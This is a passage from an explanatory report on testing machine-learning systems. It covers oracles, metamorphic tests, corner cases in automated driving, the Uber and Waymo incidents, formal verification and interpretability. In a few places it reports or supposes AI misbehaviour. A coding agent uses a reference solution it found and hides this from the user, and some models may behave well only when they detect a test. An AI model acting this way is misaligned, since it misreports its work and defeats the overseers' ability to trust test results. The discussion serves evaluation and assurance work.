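However the tester chooses the inputs, the test also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether each output is correct. Software engineers call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. For the brake, the oracle is usually a person who has marked the pedestrians in each image, and people make mistakes. If 0.5% of the labels in a test of 3,000 images are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make 15 errors. The tester can have those 15 images rechecked, but will not notice an image in which the model and the labeller overlooked the same person.

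Oracles for agents can be much worse. An earlier study cited by Rabanser and colleagues found errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, and the agents' measured accuracy was significantly higher. The agents also seemed better at judging their own success, because the faulty answer key had made some of them look overconfident when they were right.

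*DeepXplore* avoids the need for labels by giving the same image to several networks. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, although they may also all make the same mistake. Metamorphic testing needs only one network. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. Renumbering the junctions of a power grid, which should leave the answers unchanged, was a test of this kind. Here is one for the brake:

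- **Input:** a street photograph that nobody has labelled.
- **Change:** mirror it from left to right.
- **Required relation:** the model detects a pedestrian in both versions or in neither.

If the model's answer changes for 40 of 10,000 photographs, it has made at least 40 errors, and the manufacturer has found them without paying anyone to label an image. But a model that never detects anybody would pass. The relation also has to be true. A little artificial rain should not stop the model from detecting a pedestrian, but enough rain would hide the person from a human driver too.

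Behavioural checklists instead use inputs so simple that the right answer is obvious. The best-known example is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for language software. A tester lists the abilities a model needs, such as understanding negation, and writes sentence templates that a program fills in to produce many cases. CheckList also includes metamorphic tests, which change a detail that should not affect the answer, such as a place name. One commercial program that judges whether text is positive or negative failed 76.4% of the simple negation tests and 20.8% of the tests that changed names or places. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

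Those failure rates belong to the software of 2020, but the method carries over to newer systems. Suppose a shop uses a language model that can cancel orders. A tester might write this template:

- **Message:** "I {don't want / never asked / have decided not} to cancel my {order / subscription / booking}."
- **Required behaviour:** the agent cancels nothing.

This produces nine messages with one undisputed answer, and the tester should send each one several times. Rephrasing the messages would add a metamorphic test. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and found that some models were much more sensitive to wording than others, though most coped well with technical faults such as a tool that failed to respond.

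A pass on a checklist shows that the model has certain basic abilities under simple conditions. It doesn't give an overall failure rate, because the tester invented the messages rather than sampling them from customers. Longer answers, such as advice about a medical symptom, rarely have one correct form, so testers often use another language model to judge them. Rabanser and colleagues did this when they checked agents for safety violations, and they acknowledge that the judge may be unreliable.

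### How test suites lose their value

A test suite can become less informative even if its contents do not change. The most direct cause is contamination, in which test questions enter a model's training data and inflate its score, as overlapping images did for the brake. Benchmarks published on the web are especially vulnerable because developers collect training text there.

The usual defence is to keep the test secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* explains that outside researchers can contribute datasets and receive a comparison of leading models in return. But outsiders cannot check a secret test for errors like those in τ-bench, so they have to trust whoever runs it.

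An agent can also find answers during the test. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's report on its Fable 5 model. A coding agent found a reference solution in the project's version history, used it, and did not mention this in its report to the user. Keeping a dataset out of training would not have prevented this. The testers would have had to remove the solution from the agent's environment or read the record of its actions.

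A test is saturated when most models score close to the maximum. Rabanser and colleagues found this in their tests of technical faults and altered data formats, where the scores hardly distinguished most models. Saturation makes it hard to rank models, but it matters less for assurance. If every candidate for the brake passes a sound test of 3,000 encounters, the manufacturer has still learned what it needed to know. Assurance becomes difficult when the models' remaining failures are fewer than the errors in the answer key.

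Developers can also train towards a test without copying its questions. Suppose the manufacturer trains 20 candidate models, each of which misses exactly 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and tests them all on samples of 3,000 encounters. Each has a 5% chance of passing with no misses. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 passes, and the manufacturer may then install it as proven. Repeatedly fixing the failures that one suite reveals has a similar effect, because the model improves more on those cases than on others. The manufacturer can avoid this by using one suite for development and keeping another for the final decision. Once a final test has influenced the next round of training, the manufacturer needs a new final test.

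### From vehicle testing to alignment

Coverage-driven verification combines most of these tools. The method comes from chip design, and makers of autonomous vehicles also use it. Testers map the relevant dimensions, generate random situations in each area, record where the system fails, and refine the map as they learn. In 2026, Yoav Hollander of Foretellix, who helped develop the method, proposed applying it to alignment training.

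Hollander started from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. By his account, Anthropic found that showing a model examples of good behaviour barely helped, while training it on documents about its principles and on fictional stories reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of more than three. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could not train on every possible scenario. Hollander suggests using a map to choose the stories. Its dimensions might include the type of temptation and the model's role, with each pairing of a temptation and a role forming a "bucket". One bucket could contain situations in which a model running a company is tempted by profit, with all other details varied at random.

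Developers would write stories for each bucket, train the model on them, and test it in simulations from the same map. When it fails, they would vary the details to see how far the problem extends, then train on the whole area instead of the single case. They would retest every bucket after any long period of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success and may pick up unwanted behaviors.

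The map would show where testing is incomplete. In Hollander's made-up example, the bucket with the company and the profit motive has a failure rate of only 0.5%, but testers have run just 23% of the planned tests there. Another has a failure rate of 1.1% with all its tests complete. An overall average would hide how little anyone knows about the first bucket.

Hollander acknowledges the proposal's limits, calling it "a methodology import argument, not a result" on the Effective Altruism Forum. He regards the number of possible dimensions as perhaps the hardest problem, because a model that can run any business has no fixed list of conditions comparable to light and weather for the brake. Someone also has to write checks that recognise bad behaviour, and may not think to check for something like secret price-fixing. In his example from robotics, a stationary delivery robot blocked a wheelchair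 user from leaving a crossing, and nobody had written a rule that doing nothing can be unsafe.

One commenter objected that the method would add little if developers rely on giving a model good character, since chief executives don't become more ethical with experience. Hollander replied that developers would still need to find out where the character training had worked and where it hadn't. This is a convincing argument for testing with a map, but a weaker one for using the same map in training. A model trained on stories from every bucket may have learned to handle those buckets, and tests drawn from them would not show how it behaves outside them. Random variation within each bucket reduces this problem but does not remove it. Testing on dimensions kept out of training would be a better check. A later post, Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), lists independent verification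 and a search for missing situations among the requirements.

Hollander's most serious doubt is about models that behave well only when they detect a test. Randomly varied tests can catch a model that hides bad behaviour only where it expects a check, but not one that recognises tests in general. The brake's model cannot adapt its behaviour to being tested, so 3,000 clean encounters are evidence of how it will perform on the road, provided they are a fair sample of what it will meet there. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, 3,000 clean tests put an upper bound only on its failure rate under testing. Hollander suggests examining saved earlier versions of such a model, because an ability to deceive testers would probably develop gradually and be easier to detect while it was incomplete.

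## Corner cases: finding rare failures and judging what they prove

A random sample of 3,000 encounters will probably contain nobody on stilts and nobody stepping out from behind a parked trailer, so testers also search for corner cases, which are unusual situations in which the brake is likely to fail. Some engineers define corner cases by their rarity in the world or in a dataset, and others by the mistakes a particular model makes. The definition affects who can list corner cases and how long the list stays valid.

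### Rare situations or wrong answers

*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) uses "corner case" for data that are rare or show a critical situation, and that datasets hardly contain. Finding the brake's corner cases in this sense would mean comparing its dataset with what happens on the road. Some engineers instead use the term for situations outside the operating domain, such as deep snow for a brake meant for clear roads. Under that definition, the manufacturer can get rid of a corner case by redrawing the domain, without improving the brake.

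The term has a narrower meaning in software testing. In *Introducing Edge Cases*, Kalisvaart (2021) explains that a single parameter triggers an edge case, while a corner case takes a combination. If a brake fails whenever the light is very poor, that is an edge case, but if it fails only when someone crouches in the rain at night, that is a corner case. Testing every pair of conditions can miss the second fault because it takes three conditions to trigger it.

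*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a corner case in driving exists when a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict a relevant object in a relevant location. This excludes an aircraft entering the picture, which may be unpredictable but doesn't matter to the driver, and a pedestrian behaving erratically far from the car's path. It also excludes odd events that the system can predict, because the car can respond to them in time.

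Other researchers define a corner case by the model's errors. In one formal version, an input is a corner case if the model's expected error on it, multiplied by a weight for the input's importance, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the brake misses 2% of pedestrians ten metres ahead and 30% of pedestrians 150 metres away. If the manufacturer gives the near ones a weight of 1 and the distant ones a weight of 0.02, the products are 0.02 and 0.006. With a threshold of 0.01, only the near pedestrians are corner cases, even though they are not rare.

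### Levels from pixel to scenario

Most lists of driving corner cases follow a scheme that Breitenstein and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its levels run from the easiest to detect automatically, at least in theory, to the hardest. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the scheme with the examples below.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
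|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image itself | The setting sun blinds the camera |
| Domain | The surroundings as a whole | Traffic drives on the other side of the road |
| Object | The kind of object | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar objects | A storm has blown a tree onto the road |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

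*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) extended the scheme to radar and to lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The extended version, reproduced in *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), separates hardware faults such as a broken lens from physical effects such as dirt on the lens.

The scheme helps people think of tests to write, but it mixes different ideas of what is unusual. Breitenstein and colleagues include a rush-hour traffic jam, which happens every working day, and joining a motorway, which is a corner case only because the training data in their example did not contain it. They count a dark, rainy street as a domain-level case, so the brake's rainy-night encounters would be on the list even though they make up 2% of the total.

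A more recent proposal, *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025), replaces the levels with the distance between an input and the training data. Unfamiliar kinds of object are "semantic" corner cases, and familiar things under unfamiliar conditions are "co-variate" ones. In a third group, the current image lacks necessary information, as when a child is hidden behind a parked car. Under this scheme the fallen tree, a familiar object in an odd place, is a corner case only if the model relies on location to recognise it.

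### Who should write the list

The definitions give different answers for three examples. The examples assume that the brake is meant to work on all roads. As before, the manufacturer trained models A and B with the same data and code but different seeds.

| Example | Rare in the data | Outside the operating domain | Several parameters at their limits | Model errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult standing on a motorway | Yes | No | No | Depends on the model |
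| A person on stilts, whom both models detect | Yes | No | No | No |
| An adult crossing in daylight, whom only A misses | No | No | No | A only |

If corner cases are properties of the world or the data, road-safety experts can list them before any model exists. Every manufacturer can use the same list, and a data standard can require images of each item. The list would include the person on stilts, which would lead to some unnecessary testing, and would leave out the adult in daylight.

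*On Why the System Makes the Corner Case* (Pfeil, Wieland and colleagues, 2022) takes the position that a corner case is a property of the model. If so, only someone who can run the model can find its corner cases. A list compiled for one model would be of limited use for another, and the manufacturer would have to compile a new list after each update.

Defining corner cases by their distance from the training data falls between the two. A manufacturer could then add suitable images to the dataset so that a situation no longer counts as a corner case, even though the retrained model may still fail on it. For assurance, it seems best to let outsiders list situations and let whoever tests the model add its failures. A situation should stay on the list after the manufacturer has trained for it.

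### How testers find them

Having experts list corner cases is the cheapest way to find them. Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples so that a film crew could re-create them. Experts are good at recalling hazards that drivers already know, but they are unlikely to guess that a model has trouble with an ordinary adult in daylight.

Driving logs contain situations that nobody thought of, but far too many hours of video for people to watch. When the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo in October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Bolte and colleagues designed a program to search such recordings:

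1. A network trained to predict video takes several frames and predicts the next one.
2. The program subtracts the real frame from the prediction. Large differences mark events that the network did not expect.
3. Another network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road, sky or person.
4. The program looks for unexpected events that involve one of eight mobile classes, such as people and cars, in a place that matters to the car, and gives each frame a score between 0 and 1.

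Engineers can then keep as many of the highest-scoring frames as they have time to study. The method detects surprising movement, so it could miss a stationary pedestrian whom the braking system fails to detect. Breitenstein and colleagues describe several alternatives. One uses a network that compresses and redraws each image, on the theory that it will redraw unfamiliar things badly. Others flag images on which the model has low confidence, but Bolte and colleagues note that modern networks tend to be overconfident, so these methods may miss some of the worst errors.

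Simulation lets testers turn one case into many, for example by taking the person behind the trailer and varying the walking speed, the light and the distance to the car. A search guided by the model's errors finds failures more efficiently. The tester runs 100 variants, keeps the ten in which the car stopped closest to the pedestrian, changes those slightly, and repeats until the car hits the pedestrian. *DeepXplore*'s program for altering images works similarly, but it searches for disagreement between networks.

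Image-generating models can also produce scenes that would be dangerous or expensive to film, such as a child running across a motorway. A failure on a generated scene needs checking, because the model may have drawn a figure that nobody would recognise as a child. The tester can show the image to people and, if the failure looks genuine, stage a similar scene on a track with a dummy.

### The Tempe crash

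On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

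| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as unknown and planned to steer around her |
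| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. The designers had also not included jaywalking among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. They had suppressed emergency braking for a second to prevent false alarms, and the car would not brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid.

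The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Jaywalking was not rare, though a pedestrian with a bicycle, at night and away from a crosswalk, sounds like a typical corner case. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking, and the company trained them for it on a closed course. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but those trips were weak evidence about the software alone, because the human operator was supposed to step in whenever it failed.

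A data rule requiring examples of people pushing bicycles in the dark might have helped with the classification. It would not have changed how the software discarded tracking history or delayed braking, because engineers had deliberately designed it to do both.

A process rule could have caught more. A reviewer who compared the operators' training with the software's design would have noticed that the company expected jaywalkers but had not designed the software to account for them. Uber's division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager to make that comparison. A reviewer might also have questioned the decision to switch off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the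 other three.

A test of the complete software with a dummy pushing a bicycle would very probably have exposed the failure. But Uber would first have had to decide to run that test, which again depended on the company's process. After the crash, Uber changed the software and simulated the same encounter. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

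### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began passing such buses. The company gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software classified some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus as obstructing it, and they drove on. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo found it by monitoring its cars, identified the cause in October, and corrected the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related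 traffic citations and no collisions.

A stopped school bus is not rare, and it falls within a city taxi's operating domain. The fault arose because two reasonable aims interacted, stopping for the bus and keeping out of its way. This fits the software testers' definition of a corner case better than the idea of a gap in the data.

More pictures of school buses would probably not have prevented the failure, because the cars had already responded to the buses. A process rule requiring engineers to retest all bus encounters after any change to behaviour prediction could have caught it before release, if the tests lasted long enough for the car to start moving again. Engineers could have run the test as a simulation, with the old and new versions both waiting beside a bus with its arm out. Waymo's monitoring also deserves some credit, although eight weeks passed between the first known case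 and the end of the repair.

The incidents continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not yet give a probable cause. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the assistant's mistake. Testers would have had to include a remote assistant who sometimes gives wrong answers, and decide how the car should respond when its cameras contradict the assistant.

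In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after the correction. Opening an inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026), but citations are an incomplete measure because the police do not see every violation.

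NHTSA's statement shows that the problem continued after the repair, but not that the repair was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while later incidents had more time to accumulate. If there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the repair and 20 in the ten months after, two-thirds would have come afterwards, even though the monthly number had fallen from five to two. To compare the risk, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

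### What a failure proves

One valid failure on a corner case is enough to prove that a defect exists. The tester has to check that the input could occur in reality and that the expected answer was right. In Waymo's case, a few incidents were enough to justify finding the cause and changing the software.

However, the failure does not show how often the defect will matter. That also depends on how common the situation is:

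misses caused by the defect = encounters of this kind × miss rate in them

Suppose tests show that the brake misses half of all pedestrians carrying a large mirror. If 1 encounter in 10,000 is of this kind, the defect causes 5 misses per 100,000 encounters, and the brake may still stay within its limit of 100. With the same test result, the brake fails its requirement if 1 encounter in 100 is of this kind, because the defect then causes 500 misses.

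For the same reason, the failure rate on a list of corner cases depends on how the testers compiled the list, so it does not measure the brake's failure rate. If the brake fails 40 of 200 listed cases, a more skilful search for failures would have given the same brake a rate above 20%. A manufacturer that publishes such a figure may therefore put itself at a disadvantage against a rival that searched less thoroughly.

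The small number of expected misses is a poor reason to leave a rare defect in place if the manufacturer can repair it cheaply or if it mostly affects one group of people, such as wheelchair users.

### What a passed list leaves out

If the brake passes all 200 cases, the manufacturer has learned that it handles the tested versions of those cases. A person in a wheelchair on a sunny day, for example, is one version of a case that also occurs at dusk, in the rain and at different distances. Testing many versions of each case makes the result more convincing.

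The result provides little information about cases missing from the list. The 3/n rule does not apply, because it requires a random sample and testers choose corner cases for being unusual. Even 3,000 passes on a list would not show that the brake misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on the road.

A random sample of real encounters can help estimate how much remains unseen. The manufacturer sorts the encounters into kinds, counts the kinds that appear exactly once, and divides that number by the total number of encounters. The result, known as the Good–Turing estimate, approximates the chance that the next encounter will be of a kind absent from the sample. If 300 kinds appear exactly once among a million encounters, the chance is about 0.03%. Even if the brake missed every pedestrian in encounters of unseen kinds, that would add only about 30 misses per 100,000 encounters.

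This estimate is useful because it puts a limit on how much unlisted situations can add to the overall miss rate. But it depends on how finely people divide encounters into kinds. If "adult crossing in daylight" counts as one kind, the estimate will not show that model A misses some of those adults. It also assumes that the roads stay much the same.

### Should the lists be public?

Sharing lists of corner cases would let every manufacturer learn from one company's accident. After Tempe, a public list could have included a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road, and after the Waymo recall, a school bus that keeps its stop arm out for several minutes. Small companies would benefit most, because they have driven fewer miles in which to find such cases themselves. Regulators could also use the lists to compare products in the same situations.

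*CODA* is a public dataset of real road scenes for testing whether models can detect uncommon objects. The paper introducing it describes the lack of such public data as a main obstacle to reliable self-driving cars. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, tests emergency braking with dummy pedestrians. In its tests, a 2017 Volvo travelling at up to 60 km/h avoided a dummy adult crossing the road. The NTSB cited this result as evidence of what the system disabled in Tempe could do.

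A test built from a list of known hazards is partly meant to make developers train their models to pass it. If every manufacturer trains its automatic braking system to stop for people pushing bicycles, pedestrians are safer. The usual objection, that developers will train to the test, becomes serious when they train on the exact test scenes, which inflates the result, or when a buyer treats a pass as evidence about situations that are not on the list.

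A reasonable compromise is to publish the types of situation tested but keep the specific scenes secret. The public list would include "a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night", and an independent laboratory would choose a new street, clothing, speed and angle for each test. Manufacturers could then prepare for the hazard without being able to memorise the test scenes. The laboratory would need to add new situations as accidents and recalls reveal them, and report those results separately until developers have had a chance to train for them. If a braking system does well on the old situations and badly on the new ones, it is probably tuned more to the published list than to detecting pedestrians in general.

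## Looking inside one model: formal verification and interpretability

Each test shows what the model does with one input, however the laboratory chooses its test scenes. Two other kinds of model-level analysis work from the weights, so they normally require white-box access. Formal verification proves that a model meets a stated condition on every input in some region, or finds an input that violates it. Interpretability studies a model's internal computations to learn how it arrives at its outputs.

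### Proving a property over a region

A verification tool takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It searches the region for a counterexample, meaning an input whose output breaks the condition. If it can show that none exists, it has proved that the condition holds for every input in the region. It may also run out of time and give no answer.

One common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the model's answer unchanged. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if

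for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x′ the same label as x

Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. Suppose the brake's camera records a million brightness values from 0 to 255, and δ is two brightness levels. Each value can stay the same or move by one or two levels in either direction, so the region around one photograph contains up to 5^1,000,000 images, a number with about 700,000 digits. A single proof would cover all of these images, which are too many for any test suite to check.

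A model can be locally robust and still give the wrong label. A braking model that misses a pedestrian in a photograph and in all the neighbouring images is locally robust there, and a model that never detects anybody is robust everywhere. The manufacturer should therefore start from photographs of pedestrians and prove that the model detects the person in each photograph and in all its neighbouring images.

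### Splitting a network into cases

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying and adding, and standard methods can quickly find the highest output such arithmetic can produce. The difficulty comes from the step that replaces negative sums with zero, called a rectified linear unit or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each unit is either active, meaning it passes its sum on, or inactive, meaning it outputs zero. A tool can consider these two states separately. For example, a tiny network might take one input x between −1 and 1, compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and output a + b. The tool has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

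- **Without splitting:** a is at most 1 and b is at most 1, so the output is at most 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property.
- **If x is zero or more:** a = x and b = 0, so the output is x, which is at most 1.
- **If x is negative:** a = 0 and b = −x, so the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

The last two cases cover every input and complete the proof. The first attempt failed because it didn't account for a and b never both being large. If the property had been that the output never exceeds 0.9, the second case would have yielded a counterexample such as x = 0.95.

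A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Their tool, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, by temporarily allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into cases only after working on it five times. It also keeps recalculating the limits on each unit's sum. If those limits rule out a negative sum, the unit must be active and needs no split. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the cases for all the others.

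### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried the tool on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. The prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes.

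Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice for inputs between the tested points.

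| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
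| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexamples had different causes. The 35 networks that violated the third property were behaving acceptably, because they strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The property was too strict, a validation problem that no proof could have revealed. The counterexample to the last property was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

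They also checked local robustness around five input points for one network. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in any input value altered the advice. At another, Reluplex found a change of no more than 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that none existed within 0.025. A manufacturer that reports robustness at a few favourable points could therefore give a misleading impression of the whole network.

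None of these proofs shows that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on whether following the advice keeps the aircraft apart. Katz and colleagues proposed combining their method with a separate analysis of that question. Their proofs were also subject to rounding errors, because exact arithmetic would have been much slower. The researchers monitored these errors but could not guarantee that every result was sound.

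### What the tools could do in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July results of an annual competition that shows the method's progress. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, which discouraged guessing.

The competition included 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, with 116 seconds allowed for each. Three tools solved them all, including the five that Reluplex had left unsolved, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits for a network's units on a graphics processor and splits cases where the limits are too loose. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. That figure slightly overstates the field's capabilities, because almost a third of the problems concerned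 sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights.

Verification difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of these properties allowed changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image. The network in a set of 80 problems about a drone controller's stability had just 275 weights. Two tools solved every problem, but the next best solved only nine. For three traffic-sign classifiers, the winner found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the rest.

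Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. One such classifier, for small pictures in ten categories, labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the images that the label stayed correct when every brightness value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a classifier trained to tolerate 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Classifying small pictures is a different task from detecting pedestrians, but these figures are far short of what a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 would require.

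Verification tools can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One did so 955 times, which its developer blamed on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The winner had one such error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool's claim that none exists has to be taken on trust if it comes without a proof. Ladner and colleagues give as a long-term goal requiring tools to produce proofs that a separate program could check. Until then, an auditor could run two tools that use different methods and investigate any disagreement.

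### Pixels and pedestrians

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "the intruder is within this distance and directly ahead" as limits on a few numbers, and those limits describe a set of real encounters. Nobody can write such limits for the pixel brightness values in an image of a pedestrian.

Properties of image models therefore usually cover a region of images made by slightly changing a known photograph. When a pedestrian takes one step, thousands of pixel values change by far more than two levels, so the new image lies outside the region. Most images inside it differ from the original only by faint noise that no camera is likely to record. If the manufacturer proved robustness around all 3,000 of its test images, it would know how the model handles those photographs and near copies of them, but it would still need sampling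 statistics to estimate how likely the model is to miss the next pedestrian.

Some researchers have tried to define regions by changes that happen in practice. One set of problems in the competition covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, and the winner settled 99 of 100. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach puts a second network, called a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator turns a few numbers into an altered image, such as a handwritten digit with more slant, and the tool checks every setting of those numbers. Six tools solved all 72 problems of this kind. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so for the brake someone would still have to show that the generator's "rain" resembles real rain.

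Text raises the same difficulty. The sentence classifiers in the competition detect, among other things, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verification tool then checks the classifier over a box of values that contains the numbers for many rewordings of the sentence. The winning tool proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. But a counterexample is only a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence.

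The brake's controller is a much better candidate for formal verification than its image model. Engineers could try to prove that the controller commands full braking for every combination of speed and distance at which a reported pedestrian is too close. Nobody knows how to express a requirement such as "does not mislead the user" as a condition on the numerical outputs of a general-purpose language model.

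### Studying a model's internal computations

Interpretability does not require a complete formal property at the start. An analyst records the outputs of a network's units, called activations, and looks for patterns that correspond to something people understand. One simple tool, a linear probe, calculates

score = w·a + b

where a is the list of activations. The analyst uses labelled examples to choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is positive when a certain feature is present.

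Suppose a probe can detect from the brake model's activations whether a pedestrian is wearing reflective clothing. The activations then contain that information, but the model may not use it to detect people. To test whether it does, the analyst removes the pattern the probe detects from the activations and runs the model on the same images again. If the detection rate on rainy nights falls from 97% to 70%, while removing other patterns of similar size makes little difference, the model probably relies on reflections.

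The manufacturer can then film people in dark, non-reflective clothing on rainy nights. A random sample of encounters might include very few such cases. In this example, looking inside the model suggests which test to run, and the test shows how much the weakness matters.

Auditors' skill at this can be tested by giving them a model with a known flaw. A separate team could train a version of the brake that ignores people carrying red umbrellas, without telling the auditors. If 1 encounter in 5,000 involves a red umbrella, a random sample of 3,000 has a 45% chance of including at least one. Auditors who also have the training data might notice that nobody labelled the people with red umbrellas. The organisers could give teams different kinds of access and measure how much each kind helps. The result would apply most directly to planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than accidental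 ones.

### Two investigations from 2026

Analysts examining a language model check, among other things, whether it thinks it is being tested, because such a suspicion makes behavioural results harder to interpret. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns more generally that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Interpretability could help here, because a model's activations may reveal a suspicion that its written output doesn't mention.

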